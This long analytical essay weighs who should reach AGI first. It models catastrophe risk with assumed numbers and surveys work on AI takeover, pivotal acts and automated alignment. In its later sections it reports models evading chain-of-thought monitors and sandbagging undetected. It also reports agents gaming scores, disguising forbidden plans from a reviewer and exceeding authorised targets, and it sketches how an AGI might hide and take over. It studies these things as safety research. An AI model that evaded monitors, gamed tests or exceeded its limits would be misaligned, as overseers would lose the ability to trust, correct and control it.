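Democracies limit their leaders' power in ways dictatorships do not, but AI could weaken those limits. A court's ruling takes effect because people such as police officers and prison guards carry it out, and they are among the people AI would replace. A constitution therefore protects a country only if it settles who may command AI systems before those systems can operate without human help. A democracy is more likely to do this than a dictatorship, whose ruler has no reason to try.

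The likelihood that controllable AGI leads to catastrophe, whoever holds it, depends largely on the speed of takeoff. If progress is slow and several companies have similar systems, legislators have time to act and a president's opponents will have strong AI too. If progress is fast enough to give one country a decisive advantage, legislators may not have time. Katzke and Futerman's argument applies only to the fast case, but winning the race also seems most important then.

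### Whether a human ruler would be worse than an AI

Alexander assumed that even Dr. Evil would be a better master than an AI nobody controls. Davidson (2025) tentatively leans the other way in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he calls a rough research note.

Davidson starts with training. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for being selfish when they could get away with it. Developers try to reward AI systems only for good behaviour, and they can monitor a system much more closely than society can monitor a person. Davidson finds today's models kinder and more honest than most people. So if we had to choose a ruler at random, an AI might be a better choice than a human.

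Those who seize power are not a random sample, so Davidson compares the AIs that would take over with the humans who would. If a thousand AIs behave better on average than a thousand people but also vary more, and only the worst ten of each group try to seize power, those AIs may be worse than those people. Davidson accepts that this makes AI takeover more worrying, but he thinks it matters less than it seems, because whether an AI seizes power depends mainly on whether it is willing to defer to people, and only partly on what it values in the long run. Training might fail to make an AI deferential but still make it kind.

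The humans who would seize power are likely to be unusually self-obsessed, manipulative or callous. Some might be sadistic or want revenge, which Davidson thinks is much less likely in an AI. He also expects an AI capable of taking over to make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human ruler would, although the human could follow an AI's advice.

He gives some reasons against his own view. Developers increasingly train models on automated tasks, which reward getting the work done and not being kind. An AI shaped mostly by such tasks might use the future for something with almost no value to people. A ruler who already has absolute power and unlimited wealth also has less reason to mistreat anyone than one still fighting for power and wealth.

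Readers on LessWrong disputed most of this when discussing *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One objected that an AI takeover is much more likely to kill everyone, because many unintended goals would lead to extinction, whereas almost no competent person wants humanity to die out. Beyond their physical needs, people mostly want things from other people, such as love, admiration or fear, so a ruler has reason to keep some people alive.

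Another commenter answered that no human has ever had enough power to test this. The commenter argued that Hitler protected his inner circle because he needed their help. If he could have replaced anyone on Earth with AIs, he might have killed more than 95% of humanity and left the survivors powerless. Even a ruler who hated nobody might come to prefer AI companions that were funnier, friendlier and braver than people.

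The first commenter still thought tyranny and extinction were extremely different outcomes, since people who survive under a tyrant may one day be free. Human rulers sleep, have a single body that an enemy can attack, and eventually die, and their heirs may be better. If a tyranny has a 1% chance of ending each year, it has an even chance of ending within about 70 years.

But with AGI, a ruler might live indefinitely behind defences that no assassin could get through. If this cut the yearly chance to 0.01%, the 70 years would become about 7,000. He might also order his AI systems to keep enforcing his laws after his death, so that no heir could change them. Nobody knows whether this arrangement could last for centuries. The ruler might change his mind, his allies might turn on one another, or the AI might stop obeying, though people might then be ruled by the AI instead.

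Survival is not always better than extinction. A sadistic ruler could keep his victims alive for as long as he liked, and one commenter thought extinction preferable to some of the things such people might do. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, anyone who agrees has an enmity above 1 towards such a ruler.

Much of the disagreement in the discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* was about how hard alignment is. If it is easy, an AI that seized power would probably still have many of the values its developers tried to give it, and Davidson could be right. If it is hard, the good behaviour of today's models is weak evidence about such an AI's goals. One commenter added that people deciding whether to work on alignment should compare a world where it only just fails with one where it only just succeeds. A nearly aligned AI would be more likely to keep some human values,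 so the difference between the two worlds would be smaller than the usual comparison suggests.

Davidson's conclusion is too uncertain to give anyone a reason to prefer an AI nobody controls. Human takeover and AI takeover might also happen together. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter argued that someone who attempts a coup with AI has to trust the AI and can't easily use people to keep it under control. The soldiers who might have stopped the coup might also have stopped the AI. If the AI has goals of its own, the coup gives it a chance to take power for itself, so an attempt at human takeover also makes an AI takeover more likely. The commenter allowed that if the AI captured a country and handed it over as ordered, this would at least be evidence that alignment was working.

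### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to share control of the strongest systems, so that nobody can use them alone. In the example of the twenty insiders, suppose that any secret instruction needs the consent of two of them. The chance that at least two are willing to seize power is 1.7%, compared with 18% for at least one. These figures exaggerate the benefit, since plotters recruit one another and a chief executive may choose the second person. Dividing authority among a company, a legislature and a court would make collusion harder. It would also slow decisions, which a developer in a race would resist, and give more people a chance to leak or steal the system.

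Katzke and Futerman think the system itself should be able to refuse orders. Just as we want soldiers to disobey illegal orders, a superintelligence would have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. This would restore a check that AI labour removes. But if the principles were wrong, or the system misunderstood them, its operators would find it harder to correct, so the lower risk of misuse would come with a higher risk of losing control.

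Independent experts could audit a system for hidden loyalties by examining how the developer had trained it, who could change it and whether it treated some people's instructions differently. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung favour compulsory risk assessments by outsiders with comprehensive access. Finding no hidden loyalties wouldn't prove that there were none, however. The auditors would also need to see the developer's most valuable secrets, and a foreign government could bribe or blackmail them.

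Wide access, which Altman proposed in 2015, is meant to prevent a small group from having the strongest AI to itself. Access is widest when a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that this reduces the concentration of power and helps independent researchers study safety. But it also lets anyone remove the safety training, and an AGI would by definition be able to do the work of a skilled team of weapons scientists. As a compromise, the developer could keep the weights and let courts, legislators, journalists and opposition parties use the system through its servers. The developer could then refuse requests for help with weapons, but it could also cut off its opponents when they most needed the system.

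Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung place more hope in measures that reduce the risks of both misuse and AI takeover, such as slowing the race to AGI. Making developers liable for harm and requiring them to verify their customers' identities would probably help too. They expect social measures to work better against misuse than against a sudden AI takeover. Once someone has released a system that would try to overpower humanity and could succeed, society can do very little. A human plot, by contrast, depends on who has access to the system, what other resources the plotters have and whether anyone is watching them.

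A developer that wants others to trust it with AGI can accept some of these limits before it reaches AGI. A promise to share control later depends on the developer's intentions staying the same. But if it has already given outsiders a veto over its strongest system, it would have to defy them openly to take sole control, and they might still be strong enough to resist.

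## How the difficulty of alignment changes the answer

People who agree about every developer's character can still disagree about whether it matters who reaches AGI first, because they disagree about how hard alignment is. A short calculation shows why, using assumed numbers chosen to make the pattern easy to see.

### The risk from each kind of winner

Let m be the chance that the winner loses control of its AGI, and u the chance that a winner who keeps control causes a catastrophe by misusing it. The world escapes only if the winner keeps control and then does nothing catastrophic with it, which has a probability of (1 − m)(1 − u). The risk of catastrophe is therefore

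R = 1 − (1 − m)(1 − u).

The winner's aims determine u. Suppose u is 5% for a developer with benign aims and 50% for one with malign aims. The 5% covers the chance that a developer's good intentions change once it has power, as Brockman and Sutskever feared Musk's would. The 50% is not higher because a would-be ruler might turn out to be tolerable, or somebody might stop them in time.

The winner's care and the difficulty of alignment together determine m. Suppose that a careful winner has a 1% chance of losing control if alignment is easy, 10% if it is middling and 95% if it is hard. For a careless winner the figures are 3%, 60% and 99%. The formula then gives these risks of catastrophe:

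| Winner | Easy | Middling | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and benign | 6% | 14.5% | 95% |
| Careless and benign | 8% | 62% | 99% |
| Careful and malign | 50.5% | 55% | 97.5% |
| Careless and malign | 51.5% | 80% | 99.5% |

If alignment is easy, the winner's aims account for nearly all of the difference in risk. Among careful winners, the risk is about 45 percentage points higher with malign aims than with benign ones, while carelessness adds only two points to a benign winner's risk. The argument from aims is strongest in this case, and so is the fear of a controllable AGI in anyone's hands, because almost all of the remaining danger comes from people. Someone who thinks nobody can be trusted with AGI would raise u to 50% in the benign rows too, and the winner's identity would then make almost no difference.

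Care matters most in the middling case, where it lowers a benign winner's risk by 47.5 points and a malign winner's by 25. Aims matter less for a careless winner (18 points) than for a careful one (40.5 points), because a careless winner is more likely to lose control, and its aims then have no effect. A careful would-be dictator, at 55%, is slightly safer than a careless developer who means well, at 62%. That order would reverse if u for the would-be dictator were 60% instead of 50%, which would raise his risk to 64%.

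If alignment is hard, the risk of catastrophe is only about four points lower with the best winner than with the worst. This is close to the world Yudkowsky and Soares describe, in which the builder's intentions don't affect the outcome.

A person who has no idea which column is right can still have a strong preference about who wins. With a one-in-three chance for each column, the average risk is 39% for a careful and benign winner and 77% for a careless and malign one. So most people who want a particular developer to win need to show only that alignment might be manageable. But that preference alone doesn't justify racing, because racing changes the risk as well as the winner.

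### When racing pays

Suppose a careful, benign developer has a 30% chance of reaching AGI first at its present pace, and a careless, malign rival wins otherwise. The careful developer can raise its chance to 50% by racing, but it would have to be less careful.

In the middling case, the overall risk without racing is 0.3 × 14.5% + 0.7 × 80%, or 60.35%. If racing cost the developer no care, the risk would fall to about 47%. If racing made it as careless as its rival, the risk would rise to 71%. To find the break-even point, let R′ be the risk if the careful developer races and wins:

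0.5 × R′ + 0.5 × 80% = 60.35%, so R′ = 40.7%.

With u still at 5%, this corresponds to an m of about 38%. Racing could raise the developer's own chance of losing control from 10% to about 38% before it did more harm than good.

That seems a generous allowance, but it assumes that the rival doesn't react. If the rival reacts by dropping more of its precautions, so that its m rises from 60% to 80%, the limit falls to about 27%. The limit also depends on the rival's intentions. Against a careless but benign rival that doesn't react, it is 30%. A company racing another company with similar intentions therefore has less room for error than one racing a tyrant.

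In the easy case, racing lowers the overall risk from 38% to 30% even if it makes the careful developer fully careless, because carelessness adds only two percentage points to the risk, while a malign winner adds 45. In the hard case, racing lowers the risk from 98.2% to 97.4% if it doesn't make the developer any less careful. That reduction disappears once the developer's m rises from 95% to about 97%.

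The chance of survival has risen by almost half, from 1.8% to 2.6%, and someone who thinks survival is unlikely might consider that important. But if they believe the numbers in that column, almost any plan with a few per cent chance of preventing everyone from building AGI would be worth more to them.

For someone who considers the easy, middling and hard cases equally likely, racing that makes the careful developer fully careless raises the average risk by about one point. It lowers the risk by eight points in the easy case, but raises it by nearly eleven in the middling case and by one in the hard case. A small change in the odds would reverse the result, so two sensible people with almost the same beliefs could reach opposite conclusions about racing.

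### What these numbers leave out

The calculation leaves out the risk of war. If racing raises the careful developer's m from 10% to 30% in the middling case, it still lowers the overall risk slightly, from about 60% to 57%. But an 8% chance that the race starts a catastrophic war before anyone wins would cancel that reduction.

The calculation also counts only the risk from the first developer to reach AGI. Suppose the careful, benign developer wins and the careless one finishes a year later. Even if the first avoids catastrophe, the second has a 60% chance of losing control of a system that nobody can contain. In the middling case, this raises the total risk from 14.5% to about 66%, excluding any harm the second developer might cause on purpose.

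Of the table's omissions, leaving out the value of delay favours racing most. The table treats m as fixed, but researchers might lower it if they had more time. In the middling case, if both developers waited long enough for research to halve their chances of losing control, the overall risk would fall from 60% to 48% without changing either developer's chance of winning. That reduction is nearly as large as the careful developer could hope to achieve by racing without any loss of care. A decision about pace therefore depends on how much m falls with each extra month of work, which people can disagree about even if they agree on its present value.

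The formula treats extinction and dictatorship as equally bad and lets m and u vary separately. If the methods that keep an AGI under control also make it a better tool for a coup, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung fear, u would be slightly higher in the easy column than in the hard one.

### Anthropic's scenarios

AI companies have reasoned this way for years. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) described three scenarios for how difficult alignment could be. In the optimistic one, methods available at the time, such as learning from human feedback, are largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse, automation and shifts in power between countries. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, humans cannot control a system broadly more intelligent than themselves, so nobody should build one.

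Anthropic expected its research to matter most in the intermediate scenario, which is consistent with the table. Within that scenario, it distinguished "medium-easy" worlds, where researchers could make progress by improving existing training methods, from "medium-hard" ones, where they would probably need to understand a network's inner workings. It also described a "near-pessimistic" case, in which the right response might be to halt AI progress while researchers worked on the problem.

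Anthropic wrote that in the optimistic scenario, the stakes of anything it did would be much lower, because safety failures would be unlikely regardless. That is true of a developer's care, which makes a difference of only two points in the easy column, but not of its aims, which make a difference of 45. Anthropic did say that it might then turn to helping policymakers with the structural risks of powerful AI. But if alignment is easy, who controls AGI matters more, and a company that reached AGI first would be one of the parties policymakers had to worry about.

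### Greenblatt's estimates

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research classifies possible futures by how much people are willing to sacrifice to avoid losing control of AI, and estimates the probability of an AI takeover in each.

Under Plan A, a strong international agreement mostly ends the race and allows a long slowdown, perhaps ten years, and he puts the risk at 7%. Under Plan B, the American government makes its companies' lead a national priority, which gives them one to three years for safety work, and he puts the risk at 13%. Under Plan C, the leading company has no such help, but it is two to nine months ahead of less careful rivals and is willing to use much of that lead for safety, and his estimate is 20%. Under Plan D, the leading company doesn't take the problem very seriously, though up to a few dozen people inside it do, and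 his estimate rises to 45%. Under Plan E, there is even less willingness to work on safety, and he puts the risk at 75%.

These are one researcher's guesses, but they clearly imply that a careful winner lowers the risk. Moving from Plan D to Plan C, which mainly requires a leader that will use its lead to work on safety, lowers the risk by 25 points. Moving from Plan C to an international agreement lowers it by another 13. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* starts from Plan C and assumes that the leading company is responsible and that its managers would slow down for several months to reduce the risk of takeover. If that assumption is unrealistic, Greenblatt's higher estimates are more appropriate.

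Greenblatt's estimates cover only loss of control, so they correspond to m and not to R. Substituting them for the assumed numbers in the middling column gives an m of 20% for the careful developer and 45% for its careless rival. If u stays at 5% and 50%, racing is worthwhile until the careful developer's own m reaches about 40%. But if the rival reacts by becoming as careless as a Plan E company, that limit falls to about 25%, only five points above the careful developer's starting value. Greenblatt did not make this calculation, but it suggests that someone who accepts his estimates should worry more about how racing affects other developers than about whether it makes the careful developer a little less careful.

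Each of Greenblatt's risk figures averages over his uncertainty about how hard alignment is. A figure of 20% could mean that the risk is 20% however hard alignment turns out to be. It could also mean an 80% chance that the risk is 2% and a 20% chance that alignment is so hard that even the most responsible company would probably fail, with a risk of 92%. Readers can't tell from his figures which is the case, so the remaining evidence has to come from AI systems themselves.

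### AI systems that fix other AI systems

The most encouraging recent result concerns automated alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems, including deception, flattery, power-seeking, and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each problem, the agents had to find a way to retrain a small open model, of two to seven billion parameters, so that it misbehaved less.

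Five agents worked on a problem in parallel. Each read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained the small model for about half an hour on a single chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents could see one another's results but not the test questions. They could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and the program rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. A run lasted up to 48 hours.

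Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that AI agents reduced all ten of the alignment failures they worked on. For each failure, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents did not know about. The methods the researchers picked for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%.

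The human figure comes from a comparison with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for at least a year. They had up to eight hours to propose a method and covered seven of the ten problems. The best automated method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was uneven because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so was partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. A fairer reading is that the agents can try far more ideas than people can, at about $4 an hour instead of $150.

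The experiment closest to the real problem used Claude Sonnet 5 agents to retrain an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The agents measured their progress with Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents situations that might tempt another to misbehave. In about 60 hours, they raised the early version's score to 65%, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The best method needed only about 2,400 training examples.

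If a weaker model can align its successor with so few resources, Christiano's 2022 hope that AI systems would speed up alignment research looks much more reasonable. Reliable methods that need few resources would also help careless developers nearly as much as careful ones, provided they used them. The difference between the careful and careless rows of the table would shrink, and aims would account for more of the remaining differences between developers.

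These results give only limited support for this hope. All ten failures already had public tests, so the agents always knew whether a method had worked. The retrained models got worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by about ten to twelve points in five of them, and the check on general abilities was too coarse to reject losses of that size. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

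A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods as cheating, usually because an agent had retrained the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In eight cases, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed it. None of these methods were included in the reported results, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

### Research that nobody can grade

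A superintelligence might fail in ways for which no test exists. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI agents could then produce research with systematic errors that nobody notices, and that even correct results could lead to an overconfident safety assessment. It gives several reasons to expect this to be worse with AI researchers than with human ones. Training rewards an agent for work that its reviewers accept, so the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. The mistakes may look nothing like human mistakes, and human reviewers may not understand the arguments. Agents that share weights and training data are also likely to make the same errors, so agreement among ten agents is much less reassuring than agreement among ten independent people.

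The argument about shared errors affects how to interpret a large volume of automated research. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 20% chance of missing a fatal flaw. If their errors are independent, all five miss it about one time in 3,000. If they are copies of one model and always fail together, all five miss it one time in five.

Early experience suggests that the difficulty already arises in practice. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation. Each project produced a couple of hundred sets of proposed changes, written in dense jargon, and researchers who read them often came away with a wrong impression of what had happened. The agents sometimes cheated openly to raise a score, and nobody could easily predict when. The score often did not measure what the researchers wanted to know.

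Anthropic met a similar problem in an earlier experiment on using weak models to supervise stronger ones. It found automated research practical where the outcome could be graded, but its agents also exploited the scoring in unexpected ways. It concluded that the bottleneck was moving from having ideas to designing tests that agents could not game. Designing such a test requires knowing what a failure looks like, and Yudkowsky and Soares think people don't understand that part of the problem.

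The ten failures show up within minutes, so an agent can try hundreds of remedies in two days. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only during tasks that last days, and to require many long runs to observe. Alignment research might then advance more slowly than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get. In Carlsmith's terms, the safety range would still grow, but the capability frontier could overtake it.

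### What the companies report about their own models

Anthropic publishes a rating of the risk that one of its models causes a catastrophe through misalignment. In July 2026 the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 rated the risk from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable generally available model, as "very low". On 1 September the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the rating to "low" because models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. Three weeks later the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low".

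Opus 5.5 had meanwhile achieved the best scores of any model on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated situations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model was much less likely than other recent models to exceed the limits it had been given or do things that are hard to reverse. Outside evaluators, including METR, also tested it before release. Anthropic's rating still got worse over this period because of unexpected events in the real world, and the good test results have not yet reversed that change.

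Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) explains the rating. It makes separate claims about misalignment Anthropic knows of, misalignment that appears only in certain situations, and severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally but has gone unnoticed. Anthropic considers the last kind very unlikely, partly because of its experience with earlier models and partly because of how it trained and tested the current ones. If it is wrong about that, it thinks its other precautions are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

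The limitations Anthropic lists include that models might be better at hiding their abilities than it believes, that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models might recognise tests more often than it realises. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier assessment, finds the system card unusually honest about its limits but argues that some of its reassuring conclusions rest on comparisons or tests that the card's own findings put in doubt. It doesn't claim that the model was unsafe.

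Even a completely accurate rating would apply only to the model Anthropic rated. Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 was far from being able to replace its research scientists and engineers, and it had not seen AI double the company's pace of development for a sustained period. A low risk rating for such a system is partly due to what the system can't do, so it gives limited information about m for an AGI, which by definition could do the researchers' jobs.

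OpenAI reports better behaviour too. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested what the models do when a task is difficult or impossible. Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra never did.

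### Whether the tests are getting harder to trust

Developers often learn what a model is doing by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol did and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on a test undetected and sometimes carried out sabotage that the monitors missed.

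OpenAI stresses that it mostly found this by instructing the model to hide, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety rules overall. It found no sign that Astra conceals messages inside innocent-looking text, and it thinks evasion may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Astra also uses a new technique called recurrent depth. Models with recurrent depth generally run information through the same layers repeatedly, so they can do more of their thinking before they write anything. OpenAI attributes little or none of the loss of monitorability to this technique, though a review of the system card on the forum LessWrong expresses doubt about that.

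When a model's reasoning is less readable, a drop in flags could mean better alignment, worse monitoring, or some of each. Suppose Sol broke the rules 100 times and the monitors caught 90 of the violations. If Astra broke them 50 times and the monitors were equally good, they would catch 45. They would also catch 45 if Astra broke the rules 100 times and the monitors caught only 45% of the violations. OpenAI's other tests make it implausible that worse monitoring explains the whole drop, since the test of authorised targets covers what the model did as well as what it wrote.

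A different weakness of behavioural tests is that a model may behave well because it recognises the test. Researchers call recognising a test "evaluation awareness". In one OpenAI training run, its measured rate rose from 2% to 20.6%, and the true rate may be higher if a model can recognise a test without writing that down. A model that recognises a test may have no bad intentions, but its good behaviour is then weaker evidence of what it would do unobserved.

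More training therefore seems able to improve a model's behaviour while making that behaviour less informative. This means that a steady rise in test scores can't be read as a steady fall in m, but it doesn't show that alignment is hard.

### Why the evidence does not decide the case of superintelligence

Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look optimistic until very powerful systems exist. Evidence favours one scenario over another only to the extent that it is more likely under the first, so encouraging results from weaker systems might be only weak evidence against the pessimistic scenarios.

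Suppose the person who began by giving the easy, middling and hard columns equal odds thinks that present systems are too weak to overpower anyone and that training can still correct them. He might then say that results as good as those of 2026 had a 90% chance if alignment is easy, 80% if it is middling and 60% if it is hard. The results would lower his probability that alignment is hard from 33% only to 26%. Someone who expects signs of a hard problem to appear early might instead put the three chances at 90%, 50% and 10%, and the same results would lower his probability from 33% to 7%.

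Much of the dispute between MIRI and its critics is about which of these people is right. The lack of worse failures so far should reassure Christiano, while MIRI can learn very little from good behaviour in a system too weak to take over. But if successful retraining is almost no evidence about superintelligence, MIRI can't treat a chatbot that lies or an agent that cheats on a test as strong evidence of doom.

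A better experiment would produce different results in the two cases. Researchers can deliberately train a model to have a hidden fault and see whether auditors who know nothing about it can find it. If the auditors succeed even when the model tries to conceal the fault, their failure to find one in an ordinary model is stronger evidence that the model has no such fault. Anthropic's *Risk Report* cites the company's experience with adversarially designed training, but concludes from this alone only that unnoticed, severe and general misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". From the company's history with earlier models, it draws the stronger conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely".

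Such experiments also become harder to extend as systems improve, because the auditors must recognise what a more capable model is hiding. People can check a fault they planted in a model weaker than themselves, but nobody can yet do this with a superintelligence. A developer deciding now whether to race must therefore choose a value of m without having seen the system it applies to.

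## Whether the first developer could stop the others

After one developer builds a safe AGI, its competitors still have their researchers, their chips and most of the same ideas, and one of them may soon build a system that nobody can control. On the assumed numbers for middling alignment, a careless developer that finished a year after a careful, benign one would raise the total risk from 14.5% to about 66%, and three such careless developers would raise it to about 95%.

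If the winner has a 50% chance of stopping a single latecomer, the total risk falls from 66% to 40%. If the winner instead halved its own chance of losing control, from 10% to 5%, and left the latecomer alone, the total would fall only to 64%. So anyone who hopes a careful developer will win also needs to explain how it would deal with developers that finish later.

Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) assumes that the technical problem is solvable. Herd, who works on alignment, expects the first AGIs to follow their owners' instructions, both because this seems easier than giving them good values and because people who run AGI projects like power. Herd argues that if takeoff is fairly slow, the first AGI won't be strong enough to easily stop every other project. More and more groups will then own AGIs that can improve themselves, until one owner tells an AGI to hide,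 build automated factories, become more capable and take over.

Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, by a growing number of players. Whoever attacks first probably wins, so even peaceful owners have a reason to strike early, and the most vicious owner may act while better people hesitate. The world has survived a similar standoff with nuclear weapons, but only nine countries have them. If each owner of an AGI had a 0.5% chance of attacking in any given year, an attack within a decade would be about 36% likely with nine owners and almost certain with a hundred.

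Steven Byrnes reached a similar conclusion in 2022, in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* According to Herd, Byrnes concentrated on misaligned AGIs that attack, perhaps by setting off a nuclear war, before society has strengthened its defences. Herd finds this less likely because he expects AGIs to follow instructions. Better alignment methods would therefore reduce the danger Byrnes described, but not the danger Herd describes from obedient AGIs with ruthless owners.

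### Stopping them by force

The most direct way to prevent later AGIs is to disable the projects that might build them. AI researcher Andrew Critch discusses this approach in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), where he defines a pivotal act as a single, world-changing act that moves humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one. The usual example, from Yudkowsky, is using an AGI to burn every GPU, the type of chip used to train AI.

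Yudkowsky argued that no weak pivotal act exists, because an AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. If the first developer used a harmless system to improve public debate, a competitor could still destroy the world six months later. To stop the others, the first developer would therefore have to trust its AGI with drastic actions soon after building it, with little experience of how the system behaved.

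Herd thinks that in a slow takeoff, an early AGI could not send out microscopic robots to melt the chips. It would have to break into other projects' computers, sabotage their work and then monitor the world for new projects. This might fail or escalate into nuclear war, and the people in charge might not dare to try it. But after discussing the essay with readers, Herd concluded that whoever controls the first AGIs will probably try something like this before the technology spreads, even if it is risky.

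A winner who believed the numbers above would accept a high risk of war to stop the careless latecomer. Suppose sabotage would work half the time but might also start a catastrophic war. If the latecomer has a 60% chance of losing control, attempting sabotage lowers the total risk as long as the chance of war is below 43%. If the latecomer's chance is only 10%, and its aims are no worse than the winner's, the limit is about 5%. The decision therefore depends on how careless the winner thinks the latecomer is, and years of trying to beat the latecomer may bias that judgment.

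Critch objects that planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone carries one out. His earlier essay *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) describes how a company might hack its competitors and destroy their data, wreck their hardware with tiny robots, generate media campaigns to get them shut down legally, or threaten to do such things unless they stop. To carry out any of these plans, the company would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, and Critch expects such people to get on badly with other organisations and eventually with one another.

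Some of these employees will leave for other companies, which will then learn of the plan. Those companies will fear for their property and even their staff's physical safety, and will become more desperate to finish first. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this raises enmity, because a team that loses now expects the winner to destroy its work.

Critch agrees that if the world lets other AGI projects continue, one of them will probably cause human extinction. He rejects the assumption that the first developer must stop them by itself. He thinks a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it reaches AGI, and can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had not believed in them. Those people could then help regulate AI. Critch also thinks humanity should have ways of destroying hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse devices,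 but he doesn't want AGI companies to do the planning.

He uses the term "pivotal process" for a change that many institutions bring about in stages. His example is an "AI immune system", which combines a far more secure internet with a network of pulse emitters that shut down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. Different states and companies could design, install and run the emitters in their own territory.

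Yudkowsky replied in the comments that this sounds less frightening only because it is vague. He argued that somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world, and that some countries would refuse. He asked what violence Critch expected to use against those countries, and who would control the drones. He said he had chosen the phrase about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are.

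This is a good reply to Critch's example, since a network that can destroy any computer is coercive no matter how many institutions build it. But it doesn't answer the objection about intentions. A company has less reason to panic over a public proposal that several governments would have to approve than over a rival's private plan to attack it, even if both would produce similar machinery. Governments can also order companies in their own territory to stop, which no company can do to another.

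*Pivotal acts means something specific* includes a disagreement about whether the concept is useful. One contributor suspects that it replaces a messy problem with a clearer but harder one, and challenges readers to name any pivotal act in the past three billion years. Another answers that AGI destroys the world by default and that no smooth process leads from the present to a good future. Herd hopes to combine the two approaches: the first people to control a superhuman AGI would declare a worldwide moratorium, enforce it with as little force as possible, and share the benefits widely enough to win over other governments.

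### Defending against later systems

A winner could also let others build AGI and use its own to make sure any attack fails. It might repair flaws in the world's software, develop vaccines quickly and search for hidden factories. This would work only if defence were at least roughly as easy as attack.

People who discussed Critch's immune system disagreed about whether it could work even for computer security. One commenter argued that engineers can already build machines that are effectively impossible to hack. Such a machine keeps its code in memory that nobody can alter, does not run outside programs, and has three separate computers that compare their results, so an attacker would have to cause the same error in all three at once. Another commenter replied that a program that looks for rogue AIs can't be so simple, because it must process large amounts of complicated data and accept frequent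 updates, and a superhuman hacker could exploit both. If both commenters are right, defenders could protect a power station much better than they could police everyone else's computers.

Physical attacks may be harder to stop. Herd points out that setting off an explosion by surprise is easier than preventing one, and Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who fear that AI will help attackers more than defenders, for instance by inventing biological weapons. But if the first developer and its allies own most of the world's chips, a lone attacker starts with far fewer resources and has to hide while its AGI grows.

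Some attackers may also act too early. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* suggests that a misaligned AI might attempt a takeover with little chance of success if it expects its developer to delete it, because waiting would mean certain defeat. Defenders would then face weak attacks first and might learn from them before strong ones came.

Most defences also take time to put in place. An AGI might write a software patch in minutes, but thousands of hospitals and water companies would have to install it. A developer with a lead of a few weeks would therefore have to start strengthening the world's defences before it reached AGI.

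### Whether being first gives a decisive advantage

A first developer with a decisive strategic advantage could stop later developers much more easily than one without it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He compares the gap between projects with the length of the takeoff, which is the time a system takes to go from human level to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks and the second project is several months behind, the first will finish its takeoff before the second begins.

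The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* says superintelligence might produce a "wonder weapon" that could get past cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems. It quotes a comparison between the only country with superintelligence and the conquistadors who faced the Aztecs.

However, the conquistadors' advantage came from how far ahead they were, not simply from reaching some threshold first. Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the United States would not automatically dominate China if it developed superintelligence a week earlier, because dominance depends on the gap in capability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a scale of capability levels on which a country at level 30 might overwhelm one at level 15, while a country at level 29 could still defend itself.

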